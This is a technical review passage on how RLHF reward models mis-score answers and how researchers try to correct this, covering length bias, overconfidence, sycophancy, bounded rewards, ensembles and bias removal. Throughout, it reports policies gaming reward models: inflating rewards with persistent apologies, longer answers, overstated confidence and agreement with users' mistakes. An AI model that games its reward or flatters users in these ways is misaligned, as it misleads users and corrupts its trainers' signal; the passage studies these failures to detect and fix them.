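A larger reward model avoids one fault but is not right about everything. After RLHF with the 72-billion-parameter reward model, NVIDIA's 8-billion-parameter reasoning model improved at nearly everything, but its score on IFEval, a test of precise instructions such as word limits, fell from 66.3% to 45.5%. The researchers give two reasons: the training prompts overlapped in content with those in IFEval, and the reward model favoured qualities that people like but that can conflict with strict instructions. People's real preferences may therefore have contributed to the drop. Later training,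 in which a program checked whether responses followed instructions, reversed it.

Huang and colleagues' results give a sense of how much length can contribute. They trained two policies with GRPO and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B and tested them on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| | Qwen2.5-3B, before | Qwen2.5-3B, after | Llama-3-8B, before | Llama-3-8B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of answers | 2,218 | 3,012 | 1,899 | 2,216 |
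| Win rate | 15.8% | 25.6% | 22.6% | 32.6% |
| Win rate adjusted for length | 15.5% | 22.7% | 22.9% | 29.5% |

The answers became 36% and 17% longer. Adjusting for length removes about a quarter of the gain for Qwen and a third for Llama. Most of the gain remains, so these policies had learned more than to write longer answers. However, Qwen's score on a second test, MT-Bench, fell from 6.4 to 6.3.

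### Apologies

Huang and colleagues also describe a training run in which the reward model had learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. The policy came to apologise persistently, which inflated its rewards, and the run collapsed.

The researchers blame the reward model, and their explanation is plausible. Safety data often favour polite refusals, so a reward model could easily learn that "I'm sorry" marks a good answer and then score apologies highly even in response to harmless requests. But the researchers give only one example, in an appendix, and don't report how much an apology added to the score or how common apologies became. They also don't report a second run with a different reward model or with the apologies removed before scoring.

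One study found that the policy represents answers that exploit the reward model differently from normal ones. For each of 100 prompts, the researchers sorted the policy's answers by hand into eight that exploited the reward model and eight normal ones, then compared the policy's internal representations of them. The average similarity was 0.67 among the exploiting answers, 0.75 among the normal ones, and 0.45 between the two groups. This difference may help to detect exploiting answers, but it reveals little about why the reward model favoured them, since any two groups of texts that differ in style might show a similar gap.

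### Stated confidence

Language models often sound more confident than they should, and preference training can make this worse. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, asked models to rate their confidence from 0 to 10 after answering multiple-choice questions. The ratings were spread over much of the scale before preference training but clustered near the top afterwards, both for a model trained with PPO and for one trained with direct preference optimization.

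To see whether reward models were responsible, the researchers added a line stating a confidence score to answers from RewardBench. In one test they compared two copies of the same answer, one with a random score from 7 to 10 and the other with a random score from 0 to 3, so only the stated confidence could affect the choice. ArmoRM and a model trained with direct preference optimization, which can also score answers, consistently favoured the copy with the higher stated confidence.

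That preference is reasonable for good answers, but both models also showed it for the rejected answers. In another test, the researchers gave the better answer in each pair low confidence and the worse answer high confidence. The models then chose the worse answer much more often than they had without the added line.

Reward models' training data seldom contain numerical confidence scores, so people probably hadn't chosen these numbers directly. The reward models may have generalised from a preference for a confident tone, which people might really have. The experiment can't rule that out, but it does show that the fault is in the reward scores, since the text of the answers was the same.

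Leng and colleagues then changed the reward and trained again. Their first method, PPO-M, continues training an existing reward model on four versions of each pair, made by adding high or low confidence to the chosen and the rejected answer. The loss is

−ln σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − ln σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high)).

The calibration method trains the reward model to give higher scores to high confidence on chosen answers and to low confidence on rejected ones. After this training, the reward model scored rejected answers higher when they were paired with low confidence, and its rankings of ordinary answers hardly changed.

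Their second method, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone. It removes the confidence statement, scores what remains, and uses

adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − running average of recent scores) × (confidence − 0.5),

with confidence rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. If an answer scores 1 point above the running average, a confidence of 0.9 earns 0.8 extra points. If it scores 1 point below, the same confidence costs 0.8 points, and a confidence of 0.1 earns 0.8.

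Both methods matched confidence to correctness better than ordinary PPO did, on two policies and six sets of questions. The largest effect the researchers highlight is for PPO-M with Llama-3-8B on GSM8K, where calibration error fell by 6.44 points and accuracy rose by 2.73. (Calibration here concerns the policy's confidence in its own answers, not the reward model's score gaps.) They also ran PPO with the same requests for confidence but the original reward model, and the resulting policy was less well calibrated than those trained with either new method. Because the comparison with PPO-M changes only the reward model, it is the strongest evidence in this group of cases that a learned reward model caused the habit, or at least much of it.

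PPO-M treats a chosen answer as deserving confidence, but people sometimes choose a wrong answer because the alternative is worse. PPO-C evaluates an answer by comparing its score with an average over other prompts, but Bradley-Terry training leaves an arbitrary offset in each prompt's scores. A wrong answer to a prompt with generally high scores could therefore receive a bonus for confidence.

### Agreement with the user

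Evidence suggests that sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, comes at least partly from people's own preferences. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises earlier work by Sharma and colleagues on comparisons that Anthropic collected. People were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's beliefs, and training against the resulting preference models sometimes sacrificed truthfulness for agreement. A reward model that learns from such data to favour agreement may accurately represent people's choices.

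Shapira and colleagues work out when people's choices lead a reward model to favor agreement. For each pair of answers in which one endorses the user's mistake and the other corrects it, they consider the log odds that people prefer the endorsement. If the Bradley-Terry model fits people's choices, the reward model will score endorsements higher on average exactly when the average of these log odds is positive.

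Corrections can score higher on average even when people prefer the endorsement in most pairs, because one outrageous endorsement can outweigh many mild ones. Suppose that 60% of people prefer the endorsement in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% do in the tenth. Endorsements then win 54% of all votes, but their average log odds are 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595 = −0.09, so the corrections score slightly higher.

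The researchers then measured how public reward models score answers that agree with a user's mistake. They used factual questions in which the user tentatively suggested a wrong answer, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, and on a slightly larger share when the user challenged a first answer with "Are you sure?"

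On the remaining 60 to 70%, the reward models favoured the correction, so optimisation should reduce sycophancy there. Shapira and colleagues tested this with best-of-N. As N grew, the chosen answers agreed with the user more often on the prompts where agreement scored higher, and less often on the others. This result is partly circular, because best-of-N picks the answers the reward model scores highest, but the researchers had measured the score differences on another model's answers. They also found that a policy trained with PPO was more sycophantic overall than it had been before that training.

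The paper concludes that sycophancy is a feature of people's preferences rather than a failure of reward modelling. Its theory supports this only under assumptions that include unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can fit any set of scores. The experiment measured reward models, not the people whose choices had trained them, so it can't show how much of the 30 to 40% comes from people who prefer agreement and how much from reward models that can't identify the right answer.

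Shapira and colleagues suggest a way to learn more about how human raters contribute to sycophancy. Someone who writes a prompt containing a mistake may believe it, and so prefer the answer that repeats it. If so, reward models should be more sycophantic when the same person writes the prompt and compares the answers, which is how Bai and colleagues collected their data. Nobody seems to have tested this yet by comparing such data with other people's choices on the same prompts.

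Other signals can also reward agreement. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after the model became excessively flattering. Shapira and colleagues cite reports in which OpenAI attributes such problems to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals. If so, the fault was in the choice of signal, and a reward model that predicted that signal perfectly would not have fixed it.

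Sahoo (2026), in *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, asked whether training a model to agree also damages its confidence estimates. He trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO for 750 steps on a reward he had written himself. It gave +1 for agreeing with a planted wrong answer, −1 for contradicting it and +0.2 for hedging, plus up to 0.5 for words expressing certainty. He then compared the probabilities that the model gave to the options in 1,000 ordinary multiple-choice questions with how often it was right:

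| Model | Calibration error | 95% interval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.097 | 0.075–0.126 | 55.6% |
| Fine-tuned on correct answers | 0.099 | 0.081–0.130 | 53.9% |
| Rewarded for agreeing | 0.103 | 0.082–0.135 | 54.9% |

Despite the title, the data show no collapse. The error rose by 0.006 over the original model (p = 0.38) and by 0.005 over the model fine-tuned on correct answers (p = 0.41). Differences of this size would be common by chance, and the intervals were about 0.05 wide, so the test could not have detected such a small effect. Sahoo acknowledges that the result isn't significant but describes it as a consistent trend.

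He also argues that the reward did lasting damage, because after a standard correction the sycophantic model had an error of 0.042, compared with 0.037 for the model fine-tuned on correct answers. But the original model, which had received no training, had an error of 0.060 after the same correction, so the comparison gives little reason to blame the reward.

The training may have been too weak. Before training, the model corrected the planted mistake in two of three sample answers, and Sahoo's evidence that its behaviour then changed is a rise in the training loss. His reward also favoured agreement and certainty together, so even a clear effect could have come from either. Because he wrote the reward by hand, the experiment doesn't test whether a reward model trained on people's comparisons would have the same effect.

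## Ways of correcting the scores and their limits

Developers can rescale a reward model's scores, collect more detailed labels, account for the model's uncertainty, change the answers it learns from, or edit its internal representation. Each correction can improve some of the five properties but leaves others unchanged.

### Rescaling the scores

Centring subtracts the score of a reference answer to the same prompt. This removes the arbitrary offset between prompts but doesn't change the best policy. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, transform the centred score further:

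log-sigmoid reward = ln σ(r − reference score).

The goal is a policy that writes as it did before training, but produces only answers that people would prefer to the reference answer. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each answer under this policy is proportional to its starting probability times the probability that people prefer it to the reference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that preference probability is σ(r − reference score), where r is the answer's original score. With a KL penalty of weight β, the best policy has probabilities proportional to the starting probability times exp(reward/β). When β is 1, the two policies match if the reward is the logarithm of the preference probability.

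Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, drop the logarithm:

bounded reward = σ(r − reference score).

This reward always lies between 0 and 1. For the coat question, take answer B (2.2) as the reference and compare three others, including the one from the first section that adds compliments:

| Answer | Raw score | Log-sigmoid reward | Bounded reward |
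|---|---|---|---|
| C: wrong price | 0 | −2.31 | 0.10 |
| A: right price, explained | 2.6 | −0.51 | 0.60 |
| Right price with compliments | 3.5 | −0.24 | 0.79 |

With β at 1, the raw scores multiply the odds of the complimentary answer against A by 2.5, the log-sigmoid rewards by 1.3 and the bounded rewards by 1.2. Both transformations weaken the push toward the complimentary answer. But the bounded reward also weakens the push away from the wrong price, because the sigmoid flattens at both ends. It multiplies the odds of A against C by only 1.6, compared with 13.5 for the raw scores.

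The complimentary answer still comes first in every column. A transformation that always increases with the score keeps the order of the answers to a prompt, so it can't improve ranking accuracy or change which answer best-of-N returns. The within-prompt quantile that Balashankar and colleagues use has the same limit. Rescaling does change the reward variance and the gaps between scores. It can bring the scores of equally good high-scoring answers closer together, but it also does this to the scores of excellent and merely good answers.

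Log-sigmoid rewards can rank answers differently from raw scores when a developer adds up the rewards from two reward models. Suppose one answer's probability of beating the reference is 90% on helpfulness and 90% on harmlessness, while another's is 45% and 99%. Their raw scores add up to the same total, but the sum of the log-sigmoid rewards is higher for the first answer. If people judge the two qualities independently, this sum is the logarithm of the probability that an answer is good on both counts, which is 0.81 for the first answer and 0.45 for the second.

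Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 policy with PPO on Anthropic's comparisons. For helpfulness, the reference score was the 85th percentile of the starting policy's scores for the prompt, and for harmlessness it was the score of a standard refusal. At every level of KL divergence, policies trained on the log-sigmoid reward won more often than those trained on raw scores, as judged by both a larger reward model and a language model. They also relied less on formatting answers as lists and telling users to consult a professional, which training on raw scores had encouraged. Centring alone made no difference, and applying the log-sigmoid without centring made results worse, which is expected because each prompt's zero is arbitrary.

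The log-sigmoid reward did less well in Fu and colleagues' comparison of eight remedies. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one epoch and measured how often its answers beat those of the starting policy, adjusted for length:

| Reward | Win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Raw score, clipped to one standard deviation from the mean | 0.0% | 3,096 |
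| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Bounded | 70.8% | 1,207 |

Training on raw scores ruined the policy, so the table mostly shows how well each method avoided a collapse. The researchers acknowledge that the bounded reward barely improved the best policy reached during training. It mainly kept the policy good for longer, which makes it easier to stop training in time. Raising the KL penalty weight from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate.

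The effect was smaller with GRPO. Fu and colleagues think this is because very large rewards can destabilise the second network that PPO uses to predict scores, which GRPO lacks. Another likely reason is that GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which undoes much of the rescaling. For the three coat answers, the advantages are −1.37, 0.38 and 0.99 with raw scores and −1.36, 0.36 and 1.01 with bounded ones. In a GRPO run with Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate fell from about 68% to 52% with raw scores but ended near 62% with bounded ones. With Qwen3-4B, the final win rate was slightly higher with raw scores (84%) than with bounded ones (81%).

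Bounding the reward doesn't fix poor calibration at large score gaps, but it limits how much can be gained by exploiting it. In the PPO experiments, the preference implied by the score gap matched the judge's win rates fairly well up to about 80%, which corresponds to a gap of 1.4, and less well above that. An answer at that point can gain at most another 0.2 in bounded reward, however high its raw score.

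### Labels that record ties and degrees of preference

A label that says only which answer won can't tell a reward model how wide the gap should be. Many datasets also record the strength of each preference, on a scale such as "slightly better", "better" and "significantly better". Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe three common ways to use these grades:

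- A margin changes the loss to −ln σ(gap − m), where m might be 3 for the strongest preference and 0 for the weakest.
- Scaling multiplies the ordinary loss by a weight, such as 3 for the strongest preference and 1 for a weak one.
- A soft label treats the grade as a vote share p, such as 95% or 65%, and uses −p ln σ(gap) − (1 − p) ln(1 − σ(gap)).

Neither a margin nor a scaled loss stops scores from spreading apart, because the loss keeps falling as the gap between them widens. A soft label does give each grade of preference a gap at which the loss is lowest, 2.9 for a 95% label and 0.6 for a 65% label, but the developer has to guess the percentages.

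Afsharrad and colleagues learn the boundaries between grades from the data instead. Their model places thresholds along the range of possible gaps, and the probability of a grade is

σ(upper threshold − gap) − σ(lower threshold − gap).

Suppose the thresholds are −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, with ties in the middle band. A gap of 1 then implies a 27% chance of "much better", 35% of "slightly better", 20% of a tie and 18% of a preference for the other answer. For a single pair labeled "slightly better", the best-fitting gap is 1.25, halfway between 0.5 and 2. For a tie it is zero, and for "much better" it still has no upper limit. The researchers also prove that if the model fits every grade in the training data, the scores and thresholds can grow together without limit, so the method needs a penalty on their size.

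They report benchmark results competitive with or better than those of the three older methods. On held-out data, the predicted grade was within one level of the true one about 85% of the time. This test is lenient, because a predictor that always answered "about equal" would pass on every tie and every slight preference.

Ties are the most direct way to train for specificity because they push the scores of equally good answers together. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) found that adding some ties to the training data improved a reward model. Training on ties alone made the scores collapse, since giving every answer the same score fits such data perfectly. The main obstacle is a shortage of data, because human comparisons that include ties are expensive and slow to collect, according to *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024).

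Labels that record how strongly an annotator prefers one answer can also help with separation and, to some extent, calibration. However, one person's "slightly better" isn't the same as a 60-40 split among many people, so calibration in the sense used here still requires several votes on each pair. These labels also add no information about the best answers unless some of the labelled pairs contain them.

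### Ensembles and Bayesian reward models

An ensemble scores each answer with several reward models and uses the average, or a more cautious figure such as the lowest score. Averaging cancels errors that differ between the models. If k models have errors of equal variance and the correlation between any two models' errors is c, the error variance of the average is

single-model error variance × (c + (1 − c)/k).

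Averaging the scores of five reward models reduces the error variance to 20% of a single model's if their errors are uncorrelated. If the correlation is 0.5, the variance only falls to 60%, and adding more models can't bring it below 50%. If all the models score longer answers too highly, averaging doesn't reduce that error. Penalising answers whose scores differ between models doesn't help either, because the models all make the same error.

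In 2023, studies by Coste and colleagues and by Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles of reward models reduce overoptimisation. Fu and colleagues, reviewing this work, note that errors can persist when the models share them. They also tested a related method that needs less computation, averaging the internal weights of five reward models. This raised the win rate after one epoch from 0.1% to 60.7%, but the win rate fell again in the second epoch.

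Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, build uncertainty into a single model. Its score is a sum of products:

r = θ₁φ₁ + θ₂φ₂ + … + θₖφₖ.

Each θ measures how strongly a factor is present in this answer, and each φ is the weight of that factor for all answers. None of them can be negative. The model learns a probability distribution for each instead of a fixed value, and training favours values near zero. The researchers hope that few factors will then be active in any one answer and that misleading ones, such as length, will get almost no weight. They trained versions of Gemma 2B on 40,000 or 400,000 comparisons and measured ranking accuracy on a held-out set and three other benchmarks:

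| Reward model | Comparisons | Held-out set | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40,000 | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% | 64.5% |
| Ensemble | 40,000 | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% | 65.2% |
| Bayesian | 40,000 | 74.2% | 83.6% | 75.2% | 72.5% |
| Ordinary | 400,000 | 72.1% | 73.4% | 71.2% | 68.2% |
| Bayesian | 400,000 | 77.0% | 86.4% | 76.1% | 73.2% |

The ensemble gained between 0.7 and 2 points from the smaller dataset. The Bayesian model trained on that dataset beat the ordinary one trained on ten times as much data.

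On the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, the correlation between score and length dropped from 0.49 to 0.12. But accuracy rose only from 33.6% to about 36%, judging by the published averages, so the model still usually scored the wrong answer higher. Safety prompts account for nearly all of the overall 3.1-point improvement on RM-Bench. Weakening the correlation with length did little to improve accuracy on mathematics or code.

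The results for trained policies are also weaker than the reported averages suggest. Duan and colleagues report that PPO with their reward model raised average accuracy on eight tests by 12.2 points for one policy and 6.6 for another, but the individual results in the same table give average gains of only 7.5 and 0.2 points. Most of the 7.5-point gain comes from TriviaQA, a quiz test where accuracy rose from 33% to 72%. PPO is unlikely to have taught the policy that many facts, so it probably changed how the policy presented its answers. For the second policy, PPO did slightly better with the ordinary Skywork reward model than with the Bayesian one (62.8% versus 62.3%).

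### Learning from the current policy's answers

As training changes the policy, the reward model has to score answers unlike those it was trained on. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) point out that collecting more comparisons of the starting policy's answers may not fix this. If the reward model can't represent people's preferences exactly, unlimited data from the starting policy gives the best approximation for that policy's answers, but the later policy's answers may need a different one.

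Instead of collecting new comparisons, as Bai and colleagues did, Ackermann and colleagues reuse the old ones and give more weight to pairs that the current policy would be likely to write:

weight = (current probability of answer 1 / starting probability of answer 1) × (the same ratio for answer 2).

In the coat example, training with β at 1 makes A 3.65 times as likely and B 2.45 times as likely, so a comparison between them gets a weight of 8.9. C and D become rarer, so a comparison between them gets a weight of 0.03. After retraining with these weights, the reward model should be more accurate at distinguishing A from B, which is now the distinction that matters most.

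For answers of realistic length, these ratios are so extreme that a few comparisons would dominate the training. The researchers therefore raise the weights to the power 0.001, so one comparison counts twice as much as another only if its original weight is about 10³⁰¹ times larger. In the coat example, this reduces a factor of 266 to 1.006.

They tested the method on summarising Reddit posts, using a Skywork reward model in place of human judgement. Over three runs with Pythia 1B, the win rate against reference summaries rose from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6% with the method. With Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the win rate rose from 80.5% to 89.6% on summarisation, and from 66.1% to 69.5% when the model was trained on chatbot prompts.

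The reweighting may account for only a small part of these gains. After each retraining, the method also resets the point from which the KL penalty measures change, so the policy can move further. A separate experiment, with one run per row, tested the parts individually:

| Method | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 59.6% |
| PPO, with the score-predicting network reset | 60.0% |
| PPO, with the starting point of the KL penalty moved | 67.5% |
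| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Moving the starting point of the penalty accounts for about 8 of the 12 points. Reweighting adds 1 to 4 points, and results for Pythia 1B varied by 2 or 3 points between runs. Lowering β alone didn't match the full method.

In principle, suitable data can improve all five properties on the answers the policy now produces. Reweighting is the weaker form because it can't supply judgements about kinds of answers nobody compared. Another method in the study used synthetic labels for fresh answers from the policy. It averaged 57.1%, worse than ordinary PPO, and its results varied widely. New answers seem to help only if their labels add new information.

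### Removing a known bias

If a developer knows what a reward model wrongly favours, it may be possible to remove that preference directly. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, do so in the list of numbers, h, from which a reward model's last layer computes the score. For hedging, they take pairs of texts that give the same answer, one of which begins "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Subtracting the average h of the direct versions from the average h of the hedged ones gives a direction p, which they scale to length 1. They then replace h with

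h − α(p·h)p.

With α at 1, this removes everything that lies along p. It requires no retraining of the reward model and little labelled data.

They tested five reward models, four of them recent. On school mathematics problems, the older model gave higher scores to long answers, as expected. The newer ones had the opposite bias and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one, perhaps because their developers had tried too hard to remove the usual preference for length. All five gave wrong answers higher scores when they were stated directly than when they were hedged. Hedging the correct answer lowered accuracy by an average of 22.6%. The correction significantly reduced both biases.

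The length correction also worked when the reward models chose the best of 64 answers to new prompts. The average strength of the correlation between score and length within a prompt fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on chatbot prompts and from 0.076 to 0.007 on school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length correction and stayed at 70.1% after the hedging correction. The researchers count these changes as no significant loss, but their test allowed a drop of up to 5 points.

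Removing a direction can also remove useful information. In another test, the researchers added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence labels to correct answers and measured how closely the label the reward model scored highest correlated with the model's own ability to answer the question. For one Skywork model, the full correction raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For another, it lowered the correlation from 0.35 to 0.13, while a half-strength correction left it unchanged, so the right strength has to be found separately for each model.

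The method failed to correct the reward models' bias towards agreeing with the user. When users suggested a wrong answer to a question that a model could otherwise get right, the five models favoured agreement in 24% to 63% of cases. Any correction that reduced this bias also reduced agreement with users who were right, or had other drawbacks. A preference for the writing style of particular language models was similarly hard to isolate.

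This kind of correction mainly improves specificity, because two equally good answers no longer get different scores for their length or tone. It can also improve ranking accuracy on pairs where the bias had determined the order. But the gap between the average scores of chosen and rejected answers generally narrowed, so developers should measure reward variance again.

### When one bias replaces another

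Correcting a bias changes which answers score highest, and the new favourites may have a different fault. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, demonstrated this with a penalty on length. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO and Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. Each setting had four runs:

| | No penalty | Largest penalty |
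|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a right answer states more confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy, multiple choice (MMLU) | unchanged | unchanged |
| Accuracy, open questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but it also made the policy more confident and much less accurate on open questions. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change.

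Lamparth and colleagues interpret this as pressure moving from length to confidence. A simpler mechanism may explain part of it. Hedges take up tokens, so penalizing length also penalizes hedging, and shorter answers leave less room to work out a fact. Either way, a developer who measured only length would have concluded that the correction worked.

They also prove that tests on a fixed set of answers can't rule this out. The theorem keeps the reward model, the correction, the true quality function and the test answers the same, and changes only the starting policy. With four different starting policies, the same correction leads to four outcomes:

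- True quality improves and no other irrelevant feature changes.
- True quality improves, but another irrelevant feature changes too.
- True quality stalls or falls while another irrelevant feature changes.
- True quality falls without such a change.

Every measure computed from the test answers is identical in all four cases, even if it uses the true quality of each answer.

Removing a reward for length can also change how training affects confidence. Suppose that a reward model adds 0.5 points for each standard deviation of length and 0.2 for each standard deviation of confidence. In the starting policy's answers, length and confidence are normally distributed with correlation c, and β is 1. Training then raises average confidence by 0.2 + 0.5c standard deviations without the correction and by 0.2 with it. If c is zero, the correction has no effect on confidence. If short answers tend to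 be more confident and c is −0.6, training lowers confidence by 0.1 without the correction and raises it by 0.2 with it. The test answers come from other models, so they can't be used to estimate c.

The theorem therefore concerns benchmarks of ready-made answers. A large sample from the starting policy would reveal c, and the researchers recommend best-of-N on such a sample as one test. They prove that measuring true quality and the other features in the policies trained before and after the correction is enough to tell the four outcomes apart. This guarantee covers only the features measured. They suggest measuring at least length, confidence and sycophancy, with two different starting policies.

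None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with this evidence, and five had lowered true quality in at least one setting. In one case, the researchers re-tested a method that fits a curve of score against length and subtracts it from the scores. Across all prompts together, the average correlation with length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Within individual prompts, however, four of the five reward models now favoured shorter answers, and in three of them this bias was stronger than the original length bias in either direction. Pooling the prompts had hidden this, much as it can hide compression.

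### An audit of one reward model

Suppose a developer is considering a reward model that scores 85% on a public benchmark (all figures in this example are invented). The developer takes 500 prompts like those planned for training and draws 64 answers to each from the starting policy. After a short trial run of reinforcement learning, the developer draws another 64 answers per prompt from the trained policy.

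| Property | Measurement | Answers to use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking accuracy | Share of unequal pairs in the right order | Pairs from the starting policy | 68% |
| Calibration | Reliability curve and Brier score for the raw gaps | Pairs from the starting policy, with ten people voting on each | A gap of 2.2 goes with a 75% preference, and a gap of 1.1 with 63% |
| Reward variance | Variance for each prompt separately | All 64 answers, before and after the trial | Close to zero on a fifth of the prompts |
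| Specificity | Share of equal pairs with a gap of at most 0.4 | Pairs of correct answers, and copies of one answer with a compliment, a hedge or padding added | 45%; a compliment adds 0.5 points |
| Tail calibration | Share correct among the top four answers, minus the share correct among all 64 | Answers from before and after the trial | +14 points before, −8 points after |

The benchmark overstated the reward model's accuracy on this policy's answers by 17 percentage points. The calibration fault is the easiest to correct. A score gap of 2.2 should correspond to a 90% preference for the higher-scored answer, and a gap of 1.1 to a 75% preference. The model's gaps are about twice as large as they should be, and doubling β, the weight on the KL penalty, compensates for this.

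When the scores for a prompt's answers barely vary, the developer has to check whether the answers really are equally good. If they are, the developer can drop the prompt. If they aren't, the reward model is missing a real difference and needs to be trained on comparisons that include it.

The problem in the last row is the most serious, and it was not visible in the answers from before the trial. Rescaling the scores will not help, because they put the top answers in the wrong order. Capping N or stopping earlier would limit the damage. To repair the scores, the developer has to have people compare the top answers from the trial, with ties allowed, and train the reward model on the results. The refined rubrics in Zhang and colleagues' work can supply such judgements instead. To correct for the compliments, the developer could remove the direction that represents them from the reward model's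 representation, or group close scores as Viswanathan and colleagues do.

The developer then repeats the trial with the corrected reward model and the same prompts, β and number of steps, using several runs of each version. Suppose the benchmark score stays at 85%, compliments fall from 30% of answers to 5%, and correctness stays at 66%, but the policy now agrees with users' mistakes 31% of the time instead of 20%. The developer should then add pairs in which one answer politely corrects the user and the other politely agrees to the next batch of comparisons, and run the trial again with a second starting policy as well.
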